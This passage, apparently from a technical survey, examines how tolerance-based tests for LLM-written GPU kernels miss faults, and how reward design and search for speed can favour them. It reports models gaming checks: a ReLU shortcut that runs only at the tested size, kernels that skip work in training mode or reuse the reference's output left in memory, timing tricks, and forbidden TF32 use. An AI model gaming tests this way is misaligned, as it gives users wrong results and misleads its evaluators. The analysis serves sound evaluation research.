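The error disappears in the GELU, which turns any strongly negative number into almost zero (GELU of −4 is about −0.0001). The minimum of 16 random numbers centred on zero is nearly always negative, so the full sum and the half sum are both strongly negative, and both give almost zero. The difference would exceed KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻² only if the half sum were above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the largest difference was 5 × 10⁻⁴. A kernel that skipped the convolution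 and returned only the bias would also pass.

Standard normal inputs can also hide bugs. One of the planted bugs in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* is an RMSNorm that divides by the mean square instead of its square root. On standard normal inputs, both are close to 1, so for a row of 65,536 numbers the bug typically changes the outputs by only about 0.3%. If the inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, the mean square is 33 and its root is 5.8, so the outputs are 5.8 times too small.

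### Four versions of each input

Zhang and colleagues designed their four hidden tests to catch kernels that depend on narrow inputs. The tests leave integers and zeros unchanged, which preserves patterns such as triangular matrices.

| Factor | What it tests | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original inputs | Compilation errors and basic mistakes |
| 3 | Overflow and rounding error at larger values | Fewer failures, including the group normalization described below |
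| 0.01 | Underflow and division by small variances | Fewer failures, including the same group normalization |
| −1 | Code that depends on the sign | The most failures for every model and level, including the ReLU shortcut |

On negated inputs, the ReLU shortcut has an error of up to 1. The other two changes can't expose it because they leave every number positive. About 30% of the failures under negation also occurred under one of the other two changes, so the tests overlap only moderately.

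The group normalization kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which rounding can make wrong. For example, the variance of 99.99 and 100.01 is 0.0001, and the mean of their squares is 10,000.0001. FP32 numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so the mean of the squares rounds to 10,000. The square of the mean is also 10,000, so the computed variance is 0.

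Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on larger inputs to the size of the numbers. Size alone can't be the reason, because tripling every value multiplies both terms, and roughly their rounding errors, by nine. The ratio of the mean to the spread matters instead, and rescaling the inputs can change it because this kernel adds a fixed bias before normalizing. But they don't report that ratio, and a different mistake may have contributed to errors as large as 0.236.

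A few questionable kernels passed all four versions. Of the six that both reviewing models had flagged in the team's audit, the researchers decided that two were legitimate and still classified four as hacks.

One of the four is a kernel by Kimi K2.6 for the hinge loss, a measure of prediction error. The task has a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions and a target of +1 or −1 for each column, and it averages max(0, 1 − prediction × target) over the whole matrix. The kernel uses the target for the row instead of the column. With random predictions, the average depends almost entirely on how many targets are +1, and that number is the same whether the targets are applied by row or by column. On the standard inputs, the right and wrong averages typically differ by about 0.41/32,768, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the check allows a difference of around 2 × 10⁻³.

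Another is GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products, which ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. It first fills the output with zeros, then stops working on a row once the running product reaches zero. With factors between 0 and 1, the product reaches zero in FP32 after roughly 100 of the 32,768 factors. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack, but zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel is wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later in the row. Its speed, however, depends on the inputs. With factors close to 1, it would have to do all the multiplications, but the team times kernels only on the original inputs.

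### Why more draws add little

If a fraction p of random inputs exposes a fault, the chance that k independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, five draws miss it 95% of the time and 100 draws miss it 37% of the time, so extra draws would help.

Few faults show up in only some random draws, because each draw contains a huge number of values. The ReLU input has 1.6 billion entries, so if one value in a million triggered a fault, a single draw would trigger it about 1,600 times. Faults that depend on individual values therefore tend to show up in nearly every draw or in none. This fits the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's experiment, where no kernel failed on only some of its 100 inputs.

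For the ReLU shortcut, p is exactly zero because a uniform draw between 0 and 1 never contains a negative number. For the hinge loss, p is effectively zero, and a larger matrix makes the fault even harder to detect because the average varies less. Extra draws cannot raise p, but changing the distribution or the shape can raise it from zero to one.

### Testing other shapes

In *The Correctness Illusion*, Sarkar tested 15 correct kernels and nine with planted bugs. For each kernel, a program drew random values and array sizes, including awkward row lengths such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025, in both FP32 and FP16, and compared the outputs with a double-precision reference. The program caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention, it again classified every kernel correctly on five GPU models.

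The best case for varying the shape is a softmax kernel that pads rows with zeros, because it is correct at lengths such as 256, which need no padding. If a row contains three zeros and the kernel works in blocks of four, each output should be 1/3, but the kernel counts the padding as a fourth zero and returns 1/4.

Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs, using ten faulty and 16 correct kernels with eight runs each:

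| Inputs | Faulty runs caught, of 80 | Correct runs rejected, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 | 51 | 0 |
| Mixed lengths | 57 | 0 |
| Mixed lengths, FP32 only | 59 | 0 |
| Mixed lengths, FP16 only | 59 | 3 |
| Row lengths of 1, 3 and 7 | 62 | 0 |
| Mixed lengths, with some NaNs, infinities and zeros | 75 | 93 |
| Mixed lengths, with extreme values | 79 | 120 |

The strong results in the last two rows are poor evidence that random inputs reveal missing work, because the program treats any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returns NaN. It rejects 94% of correct runs, so it would reject most faulty ones whatever their fault.

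The short rows caught two faulty softmax kernels in 100% and 62% of runs, while the regular lengths never caught either. But short rows caught a faulty attention kernel in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed lengths. That kernel leaves out a division by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, which has little effect when D is small.

*The Correctness Illusion* lists all nine of its faulty kernels as passing a test at one shape, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Kernels with bugs that change the output by a constant factor failed in every run under all seven methods, including the one with regular lengths. For example, a GELU without its factor of ½ returns 3.91 instead of 1.95 for an input of 2, an error that KernelBench's original tolerance would reject. The evidence for varying shapes therefore comes mainly from the softmax kernels.

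Sarkar planted all of these bugs, but two other studies examined kernels that models had written. Biberstein and colleagues found faults in 600 of 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's collection that had passed KernelBench's test. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by reading outside an array, and 226 computed the wrong result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that KernelBench overstated correctness on single operations by 31%. For that estimate, o3-mini looked for flaws in three kernels per task and wrote tests for them, which people then checked. The paper criticizes KernelBench for not testing other shapes and memory layouts, so the 31% may include kernels that failed only on sizes the task did not require.

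### The case for specializing to one shape

Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep shapes fixed because kernels tuned to one size can be much faster, which is the same reason KernelBench's creators gave. In one of their examples, a kernel by GPT-5.5 loops over exactly 64 channels. Because the number is fixed, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Both reviewing models flagged it as a hack because it would ignore any channels beyond the 64th, but the researchers overruled them.

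They seem right about the speed, and someone who runs a single network with fixed sizes loses nothing. But somebody could reuse the kernel at another size and get wrong numbers without a warning. A test could accept a kernel that raises an error at unsupported sizes and reject one that returns a wrong answer.

Varying the shape also can't catch a shortcut that runs only at the tested shape. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel runs its correct version at any other size and passes. To catch both this kernel and the faulty softmax, a tester has to change the values at the original shape and also try other shapes. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests combinations of shape, number format and memory layout, and describes this as complementary to hidden input distributions.

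### Tasks with a constant answer

On some tasks, a kernel can skip all the work and still be right because the correct output is always 0. One KernelBench task reduces each row to its maximum, subtracts the mean of that single number, and applies GELU. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so the subtraction gives 0, and GELU of 0 is 0. Another task replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0.

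Zhang and colleagues found three such tasks by running each reference with three random seeds on all four versions of its inputs. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. No correctness test can reject these kernels, because zero is the correct answer for every input. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) reports that models frequently exploited the task with the row maximum, and excludes that task from its evaluation.

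METR had filtered KernelBench more broadly in February 2025. It excluded tasks with outputs within ±0.01, tasks with nearly uniform outputs, and tasks whose outputs barely changed with the random seed, since a kernel could store the answer and return it. The filters removed 45 of 250 tasks. Typical examples were the mean of a softmax, which is always one divided by the number of entries, and ReLU applied to x − 2, which is zero for about 98% of standard normal inputs and for every input between 0 and 1.

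Averages over large arrays were a subtler problem because they hardly vary from one random input to the next. METR fixed some of these tasks by also randomizing the variance of the inputs.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab replaced a task only if it couldn't be repaired. It reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax applied after a global mean, which always returned ones. It kept some of the large reductions that METR had flagged, because real networks use them.

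### What each remedy catches

The table shows which remedies would catch five of the faults described above. The first three remedies apply at the tested shape.

| Fault | Relative error | Known property of the output | Rescaled or negated inputs | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over separate chunks (BF16) | caught | caught | missed | caught at some lengths |
| ReLU that returns its input | missed | missed | caught | missed |
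| Sum of half a column | missed | missed | probably caught | missed |
| Softmax with wrong padding | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Hinge loss with the wrong targets | missed | missed | missed | caught at small sizes |

The relative error that Agarwal and colleagues propose is

‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They require it to be below 2%, and they also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest reference value. For the chunked softmax the relative error is about 383, and for the mostly empty one it is almost 1. This solves the problem of small outputs, but a 2% limit is far too loose to catch most precision downgrades. In the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product, rounding normally distributed inputs to BF16 gives a relative error of only about 0.24%. Rounding them to the more precise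 8-bit format gives about 4%, which fails.

Agarwal and colleagues also check known properties, such as softmax rows summing to one, and compare the share of the output that a kernel writes with the share of nonzero entries in the reference. They say each of their three checks detects both softmax kernels, but comparing these shares can't detect the chunked kernel, because it fills its whole output.

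Rescaling the inputs by 0.01 would probably expose the half-column sum, since the sums would move closer to zero, where GELU isn't flat. Mixed distributions offer more variety than four fixed factors, which an optimizer could learn to anticipate. The pool in KernelBench version 0.1 includes normal, uniform, Laplace, exponential and lognormal inputs. Exponential and lognormal inputs are always positive, so they would miss the ReLU shortcut, but the others would catch it. Neither rescaling nor mixing distributions produces inputs near FP16's limit of 65,504.

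A speed limit based on the hardware, like the one in SOL-ExecBench, needs no new inputs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* flags any kernel that takes over 10% less time than the theoretical minimum. It calculates the minimum from FP16 speeds so it doesn't flag kernels merely for using lower precision. Such a limit would catch the softmax kernel that scored 283×, but not the chunked one, which reads and writes all its data and runs at a believable speed.

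Biberstein and colleagues' tool, DIRIGO, uses a solver instead of random inputs. It picks one output position and searches for any input on which the kernel and the reference disagree there. This works because most output positions of a faulty kernel are usually wrong for at least one input. Of the 226 kernels with wrong results, 218 were wrong at the first position DIRIGO checked. It found 97.3% of all faults within two minutes. However, it timed out on 1,175 kernels and couldn't handle another 1,872. It also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, so it can't detect lost precision.

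Testers can also save the checks that take more compute for the kernels that matter most. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that writes kernels for NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. Whenever a kernel becomes the fastest so far on a task, the system tests it on more shapes and on extreme values. One such kernel was correct at every shape but overflowed FP16 on the extreme values. The team dropped it, and their best speedup on that task fell from 1.62× to about 0.48×.

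## Whether optimization pressure finds the slack

Programmers have tested kernels with loose tolerances for years, and their libraries mostly work. But a programmer gains little from merely passing the test, whereas an optimizer with a speed reward earns more for any faster kernel that passes.

### How loose human tests are

Shi estimates that tests in 11 kernel libraries were loosened about 2.5 times as often as they were tightened. The estimate comes from an automatic search for edits that changed a tolerance, which flagged 125 edits as loosening a test and 70 as tightening one. In random samples of 40 from each group, 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings were real. Scaling the totals accordingly gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings. With samples this small, the true ratio could easily be 2 or 3.

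Many of the looser tolerances probably only stopped false alarms, but some are extremely wide. Liger-Kernel tests a BF16 SwiGLU block with an atol of 10⁴. The block multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the results element by element, and multiplies by a third matrix, so its outputs can be very large. If the inputs and weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, a block with an input width of 4,096 and an inner width of 11,008 has typical outputs of about 300,000, so the tolerance is only 3% of that. With widths of 256 and 512, typical outputs are about 4,000, less than half the tolerance.

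Loose tests can also miss real bugs when nobody is trying to get around the tests. In vLLM, a kernel for Mamba2 (a type of language-model layer) used a wrong memory offset, which corrupted the output for some sequences. The test used an atol and rtol of 0.5 for most settings and compared only one small slice of the output. When the developers fixed the bug, they tightened the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second bug in the same part of the code survived until a later release.

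### The arithmetic of picking the fastest kernel

Suppose that a fraction q of an optimizer's candidate kernels are wrong but pass the test. If the candidates are independent, the chance that N of them include at least one such kernel is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

For q = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this is 63%.

If the optimizer picks one of the 1,000 at random, it still gets a wrong kernel only 0.1% of the time. If it picks the fastest, and wrong kernels are always faster than correct ones because they skip work, it gets a wrong kernel 63% of the time. If only half of the wrong kernels are that fast, the figure is about 39%. The test is equally loose in all these cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the optimizer chooses.

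A q of 0.1% may be too low for faults of all kinds. Biberstein and colleagues found faults in 8.6% of the Sakana AI kernels that passed KernelBench's test, and Shah and Shrestha, using a narrower count, found them in 8.7% of another collection. At either rate, a set of 30 accepted kernels would include at least one faulty kernel over 90% of the time. But many of these faults save no time, so selection for speed wouldn't favour them. Nobody has measured q for the faults that do save time.

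Real candidates aren't independent either, because kernels written by the same model share ideas. If wrong kernels come in families of ten with the same fault, 1,000 candidates are more like 100 independent ones, and the chance of getting a wrong one falls to 9.5%. The rate also differs between tasks, which lowers the average chance of finding a wrong kernel for a given average q, although the most vulnerable tasks then produce many wrong kernels.

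Search and training can raise q as they run. A search that builds on its fastest kernels copies their faults into new kernels, and reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write whatever scored well.

### What a shortcut earns in training

Several groups have trained language models to write kernels in this way. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to improve its CUDA code over several turns. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed its model earlier kernels and their speeds so that the model could compare them. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Triton language. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that compiles, tests and profiles its own code.

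The table compares four of the rewards for a kernel that passes the correctness check:

| System | At PyTorch's speed | Twice as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 1.3 | 2.3 | 100.3 |
| Dr. Kernel | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| TritonRL | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CUDA Agent | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The Dr. Kernel figures exclude a later bonus of up to 1 for kernels that account for much of the running time. TritonRL applies its speed reward only to the part of the answer in which the model plans its kernel, and rewards the code itself for correctness. CUDA Agent gives a reward of 3 only if the kernel also beats PyTorch's compiler by more than 5%.

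Kevin's reward formula has no cap, so a single kernel that skips its work can dominate a training step. The training procedure rescales the rewards of 64 attempts at the same task by their standard deviation. If one reward is 100.3 and the rest are between 0 and 3, the outlier is nearly eight standard deviations above the average. The gap between a kernel that does all the work at PyTorch's speed and one that does it twice as fast shrinks to less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the model learns almost nothing from that difference.

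Caps limit the reward for skipping work but do much less about precision downgrades, because these often make a kernel only two or three times as fast. CUDA Agent's reward is a partial exception. Once an FP32 kernel beats both baselines by more than 5%, switching to FP16 earns nothing more, but if the FP32 kernel can't beat them, the switch can still raise the reward from 1 to 3.

### What the training checks accept

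| System | Test inputs | Tolerance | Array shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | random | based on KernelBench | fixed |
| CUDA-L1 | 1,000 random | "equivalent outputs" | fixed |
| Dr. Kernel | several random | based on KernelBench | fixed |
| TritonRL | 5 random | 10⁻² | fixed, but random in some training runs |
| CUDA Agent | 5 random | based on KernelBench | fixed |

None of these definitions of correctness restricts the number formats that a kernel may use internally. KernelBench's FP32 tolerance fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ over this period, so a check described as "based on KernelBench" could use either tolerance. TritonRL's check is clearly loose, because most of its tasks are in FP32 and a tolerance of 10⁻² lets many kernels use 16-bit arithmetic and still earn the full speed reward.

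Li and colleagues test on 1,000 inputs because they found five insufficient. The extra inputs should help most with kernels whose errors are close to the tolerance, since a low-precision kernel that fails on 1% of random inputs would almost never pass all 1,000. But a correct kernel that fails on 0.1% of inputs would pass all 1,000 only 37% of the time. The extra inputs make no difference for a downgrade whose errors are far below the tolerance.

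In some of their training runs, Woo and colleagues drew new array shapes each time the model's code ran. This raised the share of KernelBench's single-operation tasks that the model solved from 76% to 88% in one pair of runs and left it at 78% in another. The original training tasks often used 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 arrays, and one example of a task with random shapes draws each dimension from between 1 and 10. Arrays that small can reveal indexing mistakes, but their sums are too short to accumulate much rounding error.

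Dai and colleagues removed training tasks whose outputs were constant or numerically indistinguishable for different inputs. If this filter used the same tolerance as the correctness check, it would also have removed tasks like KernelBench's softmax, where a kernel can pass by writing zeros.

### The exploits that training revealed

Baronio and colleagues found a serious flaw in KernelBench unrelated to tolerance. The benchmark ran the reference immediately before the tested kernel, and the kernel could receive the same block of memory that had held the reference's output. If the kernel filled only part of the block, the rest still held the reference's correct answers, so the kernel passed. The team fixed this by running the tested kernel first. They don't say how often their model had benefited from the flaw.

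Liu and colleagues show a kernel that skipped the real computation when PyTorch was in training mode, which is the default. The code also defined a Triton kernel but never called it. Their environment now records which Triton kernels run and rejects code that runs none. With this check, the share of hacked answers on KernelBench's short chains of operations fell from about 20% to 3% during training. Training on a speed reward can therefore reduce cheating that a check detects, but this one doesn't measure precision.

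Woo and colleagues describe exploits such as returning fixed constants and leaving the main operation to PyTorch. CUDA-L1's introduction describes a timing trick. Dai and colleagues mainly list rules that protect the test scripts and stop the agent from calling PyTorch's own functions.

None of the exploits described in these papers is a precision downgrade. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't use downgrades, because a kernel that lowers precision but stays within the tolerance counts as correct. Finding out would require measuring the share of lower-precision kernels at several points in training. On short chains of operations, CUDA Agent's kernels run on average 2.8 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler, but that average alone can't show whether lower precision contributed.

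Leaving out work can also be legitimate. One KernelBench task turns a list of numbers into a diagonal matrix and multiplies it by a second matrix. CUDA-L1's model wrote code that instead multiplies each row of the second matrix by the corresponding number in the list. This code ran 64 times as fast because it skips the multiplications by zero, and it is mathematically equivalent for finite numbers. A rule that treated every large reduction in work as suspicious would penalize the kind of optimization that the reward is supposed to encourage.

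### A large search with stricter checks

Qu and colleagues at Amazon ran a much larger search, with over a thousand agent sessions at once, on NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, which the team didn't train further, so any optimization pressure came from choosing among kernels and building on earlier ones.

Every kernel had to pass the benchmark's own test on all its array shapes. The second check used other shapes and extreme values. It covered 95% of the new record holders (kernels that became the fastest so far on their task) but only 2.6% of all kernels, which limited the computation needed. Of the record holders it tested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% were definitely not robust. Before submitting a kernel, the team repeated the check with 16 random seeds.

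The second check exposed a precision downgrade on task L2/001, which computes gradients for an attention block in FP32. The fastest early kernel rounded its numbers to FP16 for the matrix products and ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It passed NVIDIA's test despite the tight tolerance, but failed on some of the additional shapes because its rounding error grew with the length of the sums.

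The next version split numbers into parts to preserve more digits, and its speed fell to 4.26 times the baseline. Another fix lowered it to 4.17, and that version passed on all six shapes. The search beat the old record after another 3% of the run's total time and eventually reached 15.20. The best kernel that didn't descend from the more accurate version reached 13.51. On this task, giving up the downgrade therefore reduced speed only temporarily.

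Dropping the kernel that overflowed FP16 hurt performance more, since the best remaining kernel for that task, L2/079, ran at about half the baseline's speed. But only two tasks ended the run slower than the baseline, and L2/079 wasn't one of them, so the search must have found a faster replacement.

Whether these two kernels were wrong depends on what the task required. Both passed the benchmark's official test, and someone who never uses other shapes or extreme values might find them acceptable. Qu and colleagues deliberately chose a stricter standard than NVIDIA's. They allow FP32 emulation on faster hardware, but they treat FP16 or BF16 arithmetic as a violation when its precision is lower than the declared type's, except on tasks about low-precision formats. Their treatment of plain TF32 is less clear, and their best kernel for another task, L1/065, is derived from a TF32 design.

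The team says the search also found reward hacks by itself. The only one they describe involves timing, and they report no deliberate numerical exploit.

### Deliberate exploitation, accident and selection

A wrong kernel can earn a reward because the model intended to exploit the test, because it made a mistake that happened to pass, or because the optimizer chose the fastest of many kernels. These explanations can overlap, and readers often can't tell from the code alone which applies.

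The clearest signs of deliberate exploitation are conditions that make sense only in a test, such as the array-size check in GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut. The training-mode trick is similar. For precision downgrades, the best evidence is from KernelQuest, where GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly switched on TF32 even though the rules forbade it. NVIDIA's count of downgrades on SOL-ExecBench is weaker evidence of intent, because lowering precision is also a standard optimization.

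Accidents are common even without a speed reward, as the vLLM bugs show. The Dr. Kernel collection that Shah and Shrestha audited is probably another example. It appears to come from the examples that Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write before reinforcement learning, so their training reward can't have caused its faults. Some precision downgrades are also accidental, since Triton uses TF32 for FP32 matrix products by default.

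Selection can exploit slack in a reward without any intent to do so. The chunked softmax kernel that Agarwal and colleagues regarded as their best result for two days could have started as an ordinary mistake. For a while, Amazon's scoring program also ran some kernels on too few shapes before counting them as correct. When the team corrected this, the best scores on some tasks fell, so the search had already promoted kernels that benefited from the error.

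These cases show that selection can promote wrong kernels, but not how strongly it favours them. The 1.8% failure rate in the Amazon search applies to kernels that were the fastest on their task. Selection for speed would be favouring fragile code if kernels that never set a record failed much less often, but not if they failed just as often. Qu and colleagues can't make this comparison because they ran the second check almost entirely on record holders. Running it on a few thousand randomly chosen kernels from the same search would provide the missing failure rate.

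## Whether the lost precision matters to the user of the code

If a program works just as well after a precision downgrade, its user gains speed and loses nothing. The downgrade harms the user if its errors grow in later steps, or if the program fails on inputs that the test didn't contain. A KernelBench task can't distinguish these cases because nothing uses the kernel's output, which METR listed among the benchmark's limitations. In real applications, engineers also judge a kernel by the whole model's performance and the stability of training, or they apply a tighter tolerance. METR expected these checks to make it slightly harder to benefit from picking the best of many attempts.

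### Networks that work in 4 bits

Many neural networks run in formats far less precise than FP32. Shi describes one, the 4-bit format MXFP4, in which each number has a sign and one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6), and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. A scaled value of 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Rounding the weights in a matrix product this way gives a typical output an error of roughly 10%, which would fail every tolerance KernelBench has used.

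Even so, AMD ran two large language models, Llama 2 70B and gpt-oss-120b, in MXFP4 for version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, an industry speed benchmark with accuracy requirements. The use of MXFP4 for gpt-oss-120b is less surprising, because OpenAI released most of that model's weights in the format. In MLPerf's separate training benchmark, AMD fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in MXFP4, about a year after an entry that used an 8-bit format. AIwire (2025) quotes Miro Hodak, co-chair of the MLPerf Inference working group, as saying that systems using "much lower numerical formats" still meet the accuracy targets.

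Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared formats directly on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 32 answers to each question in two sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Format | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| FP16 | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| FP32 | 62.4% | 28.4% |

FP32 has the lowest score on AIME, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who only wants answers from this model gains nothing from the extra precision.

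Engineers who convert a model to 4 bits choose which parts to convert and then test the finished model. AMD, for example, kept its video model in BF16. The user of a kernel that silently lowers precision hasn't made that choice and may never run such a test.

### How MLPerf sets a limit for the whole model

MLPerf's closed division requires every entrant to use the same model, so that the results compare hardware and software. MLPerf scores the model's final answers, not its intermediate values, so an entrant may use any kernel or numerical format that keeps the score above a set share of the reference model's. In version 5.1, MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, set this share at 99% of an FP8 reference for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 99% of an FP16 reference for Llama 3.1 405B.

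MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the DeepSeek-R1 reference as FP16 and gives its score as 81.91% on 4,388 questions. An entry must therefore reach 81.09%, so it can answer about 36 fewer questions correctly than the reference.

For gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons (2026) instead set fixed targets of 82.92% on competition mathematics, 74.95% on graduate-level science and 84.68% on programming. The model answers each question between three and eight times, because its answers vary. The latest round, version 6.1, still included this model along with Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-R1, according to Mathews (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission*.

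MLPerf's benchmark for cars shows how its designers choose the required share. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, give these limits:

| Model | Use | Required share of the reference's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | Finding objects in camera images | 99.9% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Labelling each part of an image | 99.9% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Finding objects in three dimensions | 99% |
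| UniAD | End-to-end driving | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | In-car assistant | 95% |

The assistant has the loosest limit because it isn't safety-critical. But UniAD, which is for highly automated cars, has a looser limit than SSD, which is for driver assistance. Shojaei and colleagues explain that public versions of BEVFormer and UniAD that use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers scored between 99% and 99.9% of the FP32 result, so a limit of 99.9% would have excluded them. The limits partly reflect what low-precision versions could already achieve, so a user can't assume that a 1% loss is safe.

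### What a whole-model test costs and misses

A trainer who scores many thousands of kernels can't run a test like MLPerf's on each one. DeepSeek-R1's answers in this benchmark average 3,880 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one accuracy run generates about 17 million tokens, while Shi's tool checks a single kernel in milliseconds. Even MLCommons limits its testing. For gpt-oss-120b, it measures speed on easy summaries and accuracy on hard questions, so it needs a separate test to confirm that the fast setup is also accurate. That test uses only the science questions, because using all three sets would take too much computation.

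A whole-model score is also an average over many answers. If a faulty kernel ruined one DeepSeek-R1 answer in 200, chosen at random, the expected score would fall from 81.91% to 81.50%, which still passes. The allowance also covers every kernel in the model, so one bad kernel can use up most of it while the rest stay accurate, and you can't tell from the score which kernel caused the loss.

Other faults leave the answers correct but make them much longer, or cut them short. MLCommons therefore also requires gpt-oss-120b's average output length in the speed test to stay within 10% of the reference's.

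Such a test could miss a fault like the Mamba2 bug in vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once. A Mamba2 layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. vLLM lays several users' texts end to end and cuts the result into chunks of fixed size, so a text can begin in the middle of a chunk. Shi reports that the output was wrong when such a text already had a state from earlier processing and the chunk was longer than one tile, the block of data the kernel handles at a time. An accuracy test that sent one short question at a time would probably never have triggered the bug.

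vLLM's own kernel test missed it too. Its usual tolerances of 0.5 let a correct value of 1 come out as anything from 0 to 2, and it never combined BF16 with this way of packing texts. The bug was an indexing mistake, though, so it doesn't show that lower precision harms users.

### One value above 65,504

FP16's largest finite number is 65,504, and ordinary rounding turns anything from 65,520 upwards into infinity. An intermediate value can overflow even when the inputs and the final result are well within range. To find the length of the vector (300, 300), for example, a kernel squares each entry, adds the squares and takes the square root. The answer is about 424, but each square is 90,000, so a kernel that stores the squares in FP16 returns infinity. A single entry of 256 is enough to cause this. PyTorch's documentation describes the same problem in FP32 for a vector with two entries of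 10²⁰.

One infinity can then spoil many other numbers. A softmax usually subtracts the largest value in a row before it takes exponentials. If that value is infinite, the subtraction gives infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. This makes the row's sum NaN, which makes every output in the row NaN. Later layers mix those outputs with others and spread the NaN further.

Such failures can be very rare. If one request in a million triggers an overflow, a test with 4,388 questions has a 99.6% chance of missing it, and losing one answer wouldn't fail the test anyway. Amazon's search rejected a kernel that overflowed FP16 only because it was designed to test extreme values.

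Small numbers are also a problem when training in FP16. A gradient, which the training program uses to update a weight, may be only 10⁻⁸, and FP16 rounds that to zero. As Qi and colleagues explain, the usual remedy is loss scaling. The program multiplies the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by a large factor, which enlarges all the gradients equally. It then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the program lowers the factor. But loss scaling doesn't prevent overflow in the forward pass, where the network computes its outputs, because the scaling happens afterwards.

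AMD's MI200 GPUs replace subnormal FP16 numbers with zero in matrix products, which causes some models to fail to train. By default, PyTorch avoids this by converting FP16 inputs to BF16, which has a wider range but fewer digits of precision. It does this only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, because very small numbers are common there.

### Reinforcement learning with two sets of kernels

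Qi and colleagues found that the format hardly affected their 1.5-billion-parameter model in ordinary use but made a large difference when they trained it with reinforcement learning.

For speed, such training usually splits the work between two programs. One, the inference engine, writes the answers, and the other, the training engine, computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch for one token is

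δ = log(probability in the training engine) − log(probability in the inference engine)

For a whole answer, the two probabilities differ by a factor of exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + …), so small differences add up over long answers. *Relax* (2026) reports an average absolute difference of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16 for a model with 4 billion parameters. The ratio of these averages is close to the factor of eight between the two formats' unit roundoffs. If the differences are independent and about this large, their sum over 8,000 tokens is typically about 1.1 in BF16, so the engines' probabilities for the answer differ by a factor of three. In FP16 the factor is only about 1.15.

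Qi and colleagues trained their model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. With BF16 and a standard algorithm, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 it reached 99%. The best algorithmic correction for BF16 avoided the collapse but reached only 95%. Training in BF16 also stayed stable if the inference engine used FP32, but that made inference nearly three times slower.

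*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) removes the mismatch differently, with an inference engine called VeXact. It uses the training engine's kernels and a fixed order of addition, so the two engines' probabilities agree to the last bit. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward peaked at 0.574 and fell to 0.255 with vLLM, while it reached 0.753 with VeXact. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact.

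They also checked whether updates had their intended effect. In the first ten steps of training a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. A probability moved in the wrong direction if, for example, it fell after an update that should have raised it.

In one of their examples, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. A reader would accept either, but the difference matters to a training program that relies on the exact probabilities.

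### Averages can hide the mismatch

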